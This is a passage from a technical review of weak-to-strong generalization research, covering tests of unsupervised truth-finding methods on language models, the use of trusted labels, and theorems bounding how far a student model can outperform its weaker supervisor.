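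The first tests used school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

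The professor's remark resembles the sentence that Burns and colleagues added to their prompts, which the training labels rewarded the student for copying. Here, the remark misled most of the methods even though the professor was right only half the time and nothing rewarded agreement with the professor.

Another dataset contained political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as it should. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except the pooled classifiers based on principal component analysis still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy.

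Online comments gave a similar result. Models were asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but with almost every method, their answers tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. The exception on this dataset was prompting with the model's own earlier labels, and no method avoided the problem on both datasets.

These results somewhat overstate the performance of the unsupervised methods. Finding a direction without labels does not determine which end of it means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever orientation scored better, which requires correct labels.

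### Rare answers and questions without an answer

For a more realistic safety task, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some harmless and some that downloaded and ran dummy malware. They trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were harmless, then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each method ranked harmless sequences above malicious ones.

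With 99% or 100% harmless training data, only easy-to-hard training on the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 regardless of the balance of the command data, because it never trained on those data. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method scored 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with balanced data.

On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did clearly worse when every training solution was right than with a balanced mix, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both extremes to hurt performance.

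For the last test, they mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and value judgements something in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on politics, Var for the variance of a set of scores and μ for its average. The result approaches 1 when the political scores cluster tightly around the middle of the mathematics scores. It is 0.5 when the two sets of scores have identical distributions.

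Some methods ranked mathematics solutions well, with an area under the curve above 0.8, but none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the two averages are equal, 0.6 means the mathematics scores have only 1.5 times the variance of the political ones. A low result does not always mean overconfidence. Contrast-consistent search, for example, did badly because it largely separated the mathematics from the politics, which the last term in the formula penalizes. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such an artificial mixture makes this mistake easier to make.

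Pooling classifiers and adding easy labels sometimes helped, most clearly on the political statements. Neither worked reliably across the three problems.

### Which of these results apply to the confidence loss

Canavan and colleagues did not test the confidence loss or any other weak-to-strong method, and they did not fine-tune the models, so their scores cannot predict how well a student trained with the loss would do. Some of their conclusions still apply, because contrast-consistent search, like the confidence loss, rewards confidence whether or not it is justified.

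The formula for the loss makes the student overconfident on unanswerable questions. Suppose the supervisor gives such a question a probability of 0.5, the most sensible label available. Plain training would teach the student to be undecided, but with α at 0.75, the mixed target is 0.875 if the student leans towards "yes" and 0.125 if it leans towards "no".

The result on salient features applies only in part, because weak labels can indicate which feature the student should learn. For example, a supervisor might judge the accuracy of political statements correctly 70% of the time, with random errors, while its labels match political leaning only 50% of the time. Training on those labels should favor learning accuracy over political leaning.

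If a supervisor judges 60% of the statements purely by their politics and the other 40% correctly, it is still right 70% of the time, because half of its political judgements happen to be correct. But its labels match political leaning 80% of the time, so a student can fit them better by learning politics than by learning the truth. If politics is also more salient to the student, both terms of the confidence loss will favour politics.

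Weak labels do not solve the problem of rare answers either, because batch balancing can stop the student from correcting a supervisor that misses those answers.

### What can be checked without correct labels

Burns and colleagues suggest looking for properties of a good result that researchers can measure without correct answers. The student should be able to disagree with wrong labels, the concept it learns should be natural to it, and its answers should be consistent. These requirements are reasonable, but a wrong concept can meet all three. A student that judged statements by their politics could disagree with its supervisor and answer consistently, and it would need little training to learn to judge them that way.

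Disagreement is ambiguous for the same reason. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student can beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, but only under certain assumptions. In the opening example, the better and the worse student both disagree with the supervisor on 200 questions. The two columns of the table differ only in the correct answers to 100 of the questions. The predictions are identical, so no method that sees only the predictions could tell the two cases apart.

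Confidence has the same limitation, because the confidence loss raises it equally whether the student is correcting an error or making one.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this for students that predict numbers. In their example, u, z and v are independent, and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The table shows the average squared error under two possible versions of the truth.

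| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's advantage | −1 | 3 |

Without true labels, the data look exactly the same in both cases, however many examples there are. The student is worse than its supervisor in one case and much better in the other, so any rule for deciding whether to use the student must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

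Li and Cai's theorems cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, so they do not apply to the confidence loss, which uses rounded predictions. But the information is missing regardless of how the student learns. Researchers may have good reasons to expect a large pretrained model to be right, such as its record on similar tasks, though that record depends on correct labels from somewhere else.

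Researchers can still use agreement to estimate the minimum number of shared mistakes if they know the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the student agrees with it on 800, the two must share at least 100 mistakes. The student's accuracy could still be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

### How much trusted labels help

Researchers can use a small set of correct labels to test which signals are trustworthy. *Trust Functions* compared several ways of choosing weakly labelled examples for a student. One was the filter described earlier, which learned from correct labels on one collection of multiple-choice questions and then selected weak labels on five others.

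The table gives the student's average accuracy in percent on the five collections. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family.

| Examples used for training | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random selection of weak labels | 69.3 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Supervisor most confident | 69.2 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Supervisor most confident after seeing five examples | 72.0 | 77.9 | 86.5 |
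| Two supervisors agree | 70.9 | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Trained filter | 73.7 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Correct labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Choosing labels by the supervisor's raw confidence was no better than choosing them at random. Choosing labels on which two supervisors agreed helped the OLMo2 students but slightly hurt the Qwen student. Students trained on filtered labels did nearly as well as those trained on correct labels in all three cases. Asking the supervisor to state its confidence, and choosing labels that way, also worked less well than the filter. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 18.7% with labels chosen by stated confidence, 19.6% with randomly chosen labels and 22.0% with the filter.

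Deciding whether to trust a student may require fewer labels than training a filter. In the opening example, the better student is right in 62.5% of the disagreements. If researchers obtained correct answers to about 40 randomly chosen disagreements, the better model would be right in the majority of them about 95% of the time. If the student had 725 right answers instead of 750, they would need about 170 labels for the same reliability. Halving the student's advantage roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, and Li and Cai prove the same relationship for their linear students.

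Checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that the student and supervisor share, so researchers would also have to check some questions on which the two agree. In the example with the better student, about 22 of every 100 answers on which the student and supervisor agree are wrong.

Correct answers to the questions that matter are hard to get. EleutherAI argues that even if a model generalizes as intended, people need to verify this with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. People can reliably answer easier questions, but a model's performance on those may not predict its performance on harder ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The models did about as well as they had without puzzle training, or slightly worse. But on the language tasks, large models trained only on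 easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

A random sample can also miss rare kinds of question. If one question in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct labels for the task itself, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. Their example is a system meant to detect when AI models break the law in ways that people would not notice.

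## What the theorems say

A proof that students can beat their supervisors has to identify something that keeps the student from fitting the mistakes in its weak labels. In some theorems this is a property of the data, and in others it is the limited set of functions the student can represent. None is about the exact confidence loss Burns and colleagues used, with its rounded self-target, rising weight and threshold that moves with each batch. But several hold for any student, including one trained with this loss.

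### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) that training on pseudo-labels can correct some of the wrong labels if the mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Neighbours are examples that a good model should answer alike, such as two paraphrases of one question. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan proved a similar result for students that learn from a weaker model in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Both results also require the student to give most neighbours the same answer.

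Suppose there are ten questions in a row, all with the correct answer "yes", and questions up to two places apart are neighbours. The supervisor gets three wrong.

| Supervisor's mistakes | Labels for questions 1 to 10 | Neighbouring pairs with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Y Y N Y Y N Y N Y Y | 10 of 17 |
| In one region | Y Y Y Y Y Y Y N N N | 3 of 17 |

To copy the scattered mistakes, a student has to give different answers within more than half of the neighbouring pairs. A fully consistent student can only answer "yes" throughout, which contradicts three labels, or "no" throughout, which contradicts seven. "Yes" fits the labels better and is also correct. When the mistakes fill one region, the student can copy all of them by changing its answer once, so a small amount of inconsistency is enough to learn them. A fully consistent student would still answer "yes" to everything.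 If the last three questions had no neighbours outside their own group, however, even a fully consistent student could learn the mistakes.

Lang and colleagues call the condition on the data expansion. They apply it separately to the examples of each class. For every large enough set U of correctly labelled examples that the student consistently gets right, it requires

share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in U > c × share of correctly labelled examples in U

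When the mistakes are scattered, this holds for any c below 1 and any set of at least three correctly labelled questions. When the mistakes are in one region, it does not hold for any positive c, because questions 1 to 5 have no wrongly labelled neighbours.

Write e for the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half, and d for the share of examples on which the student disagrees with its labels. Write r for the share of examples with at least one neighbour that the student answers differently. The theorem then gives

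student's error ≤ d + e(1 − 1.5c) + [2e / (1 − 2e)] × r

provided that at most (1 − e + 3ce)/4 of the examples count towards d or r. The proof follows the student's consistency outwards. If the student is right about many correctly labelled examples, it must also be right about their wrongly labelled neighbours.

For the scattered mistakes, e is 0.3 and c is close to 1. A student that always answers "yes" has d = 0.3 and r = 0, so the theorem bounds its error at about 15%, half the supervisor's error, although its true error is zero. More generally, a student that gets everything right disagrees with the supervisor's labels on a share e of the examples, and the bound on its error is below the supervisor's error only if c is above 2/3.

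Wei and colleagues required the student to give the same answer to all neighbours of most points. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that allows limited inconsistency but requires a stricter form of expansion. Even if a student gives a random neighbour a different answer only 2% of the time, up to 20% of the examples could have more than a tenth of their neighbours answered differently. With 30% of the labels wrong, the last term multiplies that 20% by 1.5 and adds 30 points to the limit, which leaves no guarantee of improvement.

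Whether a systematic error meets the condition depends on what counts as a neighbour. A supervisor that mislabels double negatives is wrong across a whole region of inputs, but rewording a double negative as a plain statement gives a neighbour that the supervisor would label correctly. A consistent student therefore has a chance of correcting the error. Rewording does not help if the supervisor labels political statements by their political slant, because the paraphrases get the same wrong label.

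The theorem covers students trained with the confidence loss, since it holds however the student arrived at its answers, but it gives no reason to prefer that loss. More disagreement with the labels raises the limit, and the confidence term rewards certainty on single examples rather than agreement between neighbours. Burns and colleagues gained nothing from training students to answer reworded questions consistently. The pretrained students may already have been consistent enough, or the supervisors may have made the same errors on the reworded questions.

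### Checking the condition on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested expansion on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts into lists of numbers, and it could not fit the rule exactly. A student based on word counts could copy the rule perfectly using only those two word counts, and would gain nothing.

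The neighbours were paraphrases. GPT-4 produced a correctly labelled neighbour for a wrongly labelled review by rewriting a sentence to contain whichever of the two words gave the correct label. The table gives the results for reviews that the rule labelled. The student's figures come from the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with its labels | Theorem's limit on the student's error | Student's error |
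|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The theorem guaranteed that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews, and it did. The theorem gave no guarantee for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. A companion theorem limits the student's error on reviews that the rule left unlabelled. That error was 16% on negative reviews, within the limit of 37%, and 29% on positive reviews, within the limit of 33%.

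This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The rule's mistakes depend on two words, so rewriting a single sentence is enough to undo one. A small language model's mistakes are probably harder to undo. The measured c may also be too high. It should be the lowest value over all the relevant sets, but computing that is intractable, so Lang and colleagues retrained the student on many samples and took the lowest value they found. They also appear to have calculated the limits without separately measuring how consistently the student answered paraphrases. Finally, the check needs correct answers to identify which labels are wrong.

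### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

A second group of theorems puts the obstacle in the student. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved the first of them in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), for students that predict numbers and train only their last layer. If the student gets as close to its supervisor as it can, then

student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − squared disagreement between them

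Researchers call the last term the misfit. The theorem assumes that the set of functions the student can represent contains the true function (realizability) and the average of any two of its members (convexity).

The proof is Pythagoras's theorem. A model's predictions on two questions form a point on a plane. If the correct predictions are (0, 0) and the supervisor's are (3, 4), the supervisor's squared error is 25. A student that can represent only points whose second coordinate is 0 gets closest to the supervisor at (3, 0), where their squared disagreement is 16 and the student's squared error is 9. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so the student's squared error equals the supervisor's minus the squared disagreement, 25 − 16 = 9.

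The inequality describes a student that has already reduced its disagreement with its supervisor as far as it can, so it does not imply that a student should disagree more. The table shows the effect of then pushing the student away from its supervisor.

| Student's predictions | Squared disagreement | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), closest to the supervisor | 16 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | 20 | 1 |
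| (5, 0) | 20 | 25 |

Both moves raise disagreement to 20, but one nearly removes the student's error while the other erases its whole advantage. The theorem therefore doesn't support using a loss that deliberately raises disagreement, as the confidence loss can by pushing a student's predictions further from its supervisor's.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. They measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a student's probability q and a weak label y is

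KL(q‖y) = q ln(q / y) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − y)]

Under the same two assumptions, a student that minimizes the average of KL(q‖y) has

student's cross-entropy on the correct answers ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − average KL(q‖y)

The order of q and y matters because the divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimizes KL(y‖q), with the supervisor first. The theorem is about the reverse divergence, KL(q‖y), so it covers neither ordinary cross-entropy training nor the confidence loss.

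Convexity also fails for the usual classifier, a linear layer followed by a sigmoid that turns its output into a probability, because the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, with k = 100, GPT-2 supervised larger models from the same family on four text datasets, and AlexNet supervised two image models. The text students always had a lower test loss than their supervisor, and larger ones disagreed with the supervisor more and had lower losses. But the gain was consistently smaller than the disagreement, which contradicts the inequality. They attribute much of this to the failure of the realizability assumption, since the strong models kept a noticeable loss even after training on correct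 labels. When they measured loss against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, gain and disagreement matched much better. On a real task, disagreement can therefore overstate the student's gain. The theorem also concerns loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy.

Yao and colleagues, whose experiments with reverse losses gave modest improvements in small models, independently proved the same inequality. They also allow for a student that cannot represent the truth exactly and learns from limited data. This adds an error proportional to √ε, where ε is the strong ceiling's loss, plus terms that shrink as the number of examples grows. Because of the square root, a ceiling loss of only 0.01 adds an error on the order of 0.1, which could exceed the whole gain.

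### Confidence in the bound

The result closest to the confidence loss comes from Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They drop both convexity and realizability and average over the randomness in training the two models. The price is a residual term:

student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − KL(q‖y) + residual

For squared loss, the residual is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. For classification, the same holds with averaged log-probabilities. When the residual is zero, the gain equals the variation among those supervisors. A student can therefore average out chance errors from one supervisor's training, but not mistakes that all the possible supervisors make.

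Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one idealized case, a linear regression in which the student has far more hidden units than the supervisor has parameters. As the student grows, the residual goes to zero while the disagreement approaches a positive value, so the student is certain to outperform the supervisor. They do not prove this for classification.

For classification they rewrite the bound. KL(q‖y) is the reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy H(q), so

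student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − reverse cross-entropy + H(q) + residual

Lower entropy makes the right-hand side smaller. Xu and colleagues conclude that confident students are more likely to beat their supervisors, and cite the confidence loss as a method that encourages this.

The conclusion holds only if the other terms stay constant, but sharpening a prediction changes them too. For one fixed supervisor and one question, the formula gives the residual directly as the distance between the student's probabilities and the truth, multiplied by the distance between the two models' log-probabilities. The table shows the residual for a weak label of 0.3.

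| Correct answer | Student's probability of "yes" | KL(q‖y) | Residual | Limit on the student's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| Yes | 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.99 | 1.14 | 6.18 | 5.40 | 4.61 |

Raising the student's confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 increases the gain term by the same amount whether the student is right or wrong, but the residual nearly vanishes when the student is right and grows eightfold when it is wrong. The bound therefore supports self-trust only for a student that is mostly right.

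Raising the student's confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.50 on a question it has right and raises it by 3.69 on one it has wrong, so the average loss falls only if the student is right at least 88% of the time. A well-calibrated student at 0.6 is right 60% of the time, so its loss would rise sharply, but its accuracy would not change because its answers stay the same. Burns and colleagues scored their language experiments by accuracy, which would not have shown such a rise in loss, so a theorem about loss may have little bearing on the gains they reported.

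Xu and colleagues also compared the confidence loss with four alternatives, using GPT-2 and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two replies was more harmless or more helpful. The table shows accuracy for each task, averaged over six supervisor–student pairs. The symmetric loss is the sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. The adaptive loss uses reverse cross-entropy where the weak label is uncertain and ordinary cross-entropy elsewhere.

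| Task | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Symmetric loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness | 67.4% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 68.4% |

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy for all six pairs on helpfulness but for only one of six on harmlessness. If lower student entropy were enough, the confidence loss should have helped on both tasks. The two tasks differ greatly in accuracy, and the students may have had little left to correct on harmlessness. The adaptive loss beat plain cross-entropy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.03 to 3.2 points.

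### Why reverse losses favour decided answers

For a student's probability q and a weak label y,

reverse cross-entropy = −[q ln y + (1 − q) ln(1 − y)]

For a label of y = 0.3, the reverse cross-entropy is 1.20q + 0.36(1 − q), a straight line in q. It falls from 0.61 at q = 0.3 to its minimum of 0.36 at q = 0, so training pushes the student to a certain "no". Reverse KL divergence subtracts the student's entropy from this loss, which moves the minimum to q = 0.3, where ordinary cross-entropy also has its minimum.

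Reverse cross-entropy thus makes the student confident, as the confidence loss does, but always in the supervisor's direction. It can help the student overrule a label only through other examples, because confident labels carry more weight. Suppose a student cannot distinguish four questions and must give them all the same probability of "yes". The supervisor gives three of them a probability of 0.7 and the fourth 0.01.

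| Loss | Student's best probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.53 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.37 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0 |

Ordinary cross-entropy averages the labels, while reverse KL divergence averages their log-odds, so under reverse KL the one confident label outweighs the three uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues argue that this suits weak supervision because a weak model's confident judgements are its most reliable. But they also warn about extreme noise, where the confident label is wrong and the same averaging spreads the mistake to the other three questions.

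Reverse cross-entropy also helps when the supervisor's probabilities are too close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues prove that shrinking the labels towards 0.5 by a common factor leaves the best yes/no classifier unchanged under this loss. They then shrank labels by a factor of 1,000, which turns a label of 1 into 0.5005. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while the accuracy of those trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell rapidly as the labels approached 0.5. Ordinary cross-entropy is still lower for predictions on the correct side of 0.5, but the difference is so small that it gives training almost no signal.

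### How closely the supervisor limits the student

The misfit theorems promise a minimum gain, under strong assumptions. With far weaker ones, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound how far the student's loss can move from the supervisor's in either direction:

supervisor's loss − C√D ≤ student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss + C√D

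Here D is the average of KL(y‖q), the quantity that plain training minimizes, and C is a constant. If training reduces D from 0.16 to 0.01, the possible difference between the two losses shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. At D = 0 the losses are equal.

The bound also applies to students trained with the confidence loss. That loss leaves more disagreement in place, so the student has more room to improve or, equally, to get worse. It can also make the bound very loose, because C must be large when a student gives some answers near-zero probability.

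A similar result covers calibration. For yes/no questions, it says that

difference between the two models' expected calibration errors ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. At D = 0.01 the difference can be up to 10 percentage points, and at D = 0.1 up to 31. A badly calibrated supervisor therefore passes its fault on to a student that imitates it closely, but a well-calibrated one guarantees little once the two disagree noticeably. The confidence loss takes students into that looser range and pushes them towards certainty. A student that is nearly certain of every answer has a calibration error about equal to its error rate, so with 80% accuracy the error would be around 20 points.

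Yao and colleagues checked the trend by training GPT-2 and Pythia students for more and more passes through the weak labels. As the students imitated the supervisor more closely, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards its values. GPT-2-XL eventually dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, GPT-2-Base. Calibration improved because the larger models had started out more overconfident than the small ones. Choosing when to stop training is therefore not enough to get both high accuracy and good calibration.

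### Bias that more data does not remove

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) continues the 2024 work on having the strong model rewrite weak labels. It treats a language model's output as a mixture over hidden concepts, such as plain English and pirate talk, and assumes that alignment changes only how often the strong model uses each concept. The weak labels have roughly the right mixture, but the weak model expresses each concept with errors of its own.

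They prove that, for squared loss, a student trained on a weighted combination of the weak labels and the strong model's original data stays biased no matter how many examples it gets, much as in their 2024 bound. The original data have the wrong mixture, and the weak labels have the wrong content.

Rewriting the labels leaves a different bias, because the strong model has to infer the intended concept from weakly labelled examples in its prompt and sometimes infers the wrong one. Suppose the aligned model should use pirate talk for 80% of requests, and the strong model recognizes each of the two styles correctly 90% of the time. Its rewritten labels use pirate talk for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of requests. Collecting more rewritten labels makes the estimate of 74% more precise but does not bring it closer to 80%.

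Somerstep and colleagues also show that a procedure using the original data and the weak labels together can, in principle, avoid the bias and converge on the right answer. They describe the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Like the 2024 bound, this analysis does not cover the confidence loss, because rounding the student's answers can remove the bias or make it worse. Suppose two concepts imply opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the student gives the intended concept a weight of 0.9. Rounding the label removes the 10% bias that an unrounded label would keep. If the intended concept has a weight of only 0.4, rounding removes it from the label altogether.

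### What the experiments confirm and what remains unchecked

The theorems and experiments agree best about errors that a student can reproduce. If the student can represent the supervisor's function, it can copy that function exactly, so the gain guaranteed by the misfit theorem is zero. Burns and colleagues found almost no gain with linear students that could ignore their extra inputs. The expansion theorem explains why students corrected randomly flipped labels much more easily than a real supervisor's mistakes.

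Full fine-tuning is harder to explain this way. A large language model that can adjust all its parameters can presumably imitate a small supervisor very closely, so the gain that the misfit theorem guarantees is close to zero. Fully fine-tuned students still improved on their supervisors in short training runs on limited data. Their gains must depend on something these inequalities leave out, such as the order in which a pretrained model learns the true concept and the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss also relies on this order.

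Of the assumptions, only realizability has direct evidence against it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that it failed in their experiments, and strong ceilings well below 100% accuracy suggest that it fails elsewhere too. Lang and colleagues measured expansion only for a linear classifier supervised by a two-word rule. Xu and colleagues came somewhat closer to current practice by averaging several supervisors' predictions, as a substitute for the average supervisor in their theorem. Students of up to 14 billion parameters had a lower loss when trained on the averaged labels. This supports the idea that averaging removes supervisors' random errors, but it does not measure the residual for a student with a single supervisor.

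Researchers could easily run a rough test of expansion on a large model where the answers are known. They could take questions that the supervisor gets wrong, reword each one in many ways, and count how often the supervisor gets the new versions right and how often the student gives the same answer to all of them. If the supervisor rarely got the new versions right, that would mean its mistakes fill whole regions of similar questions, where even a very consistent student could learn them.
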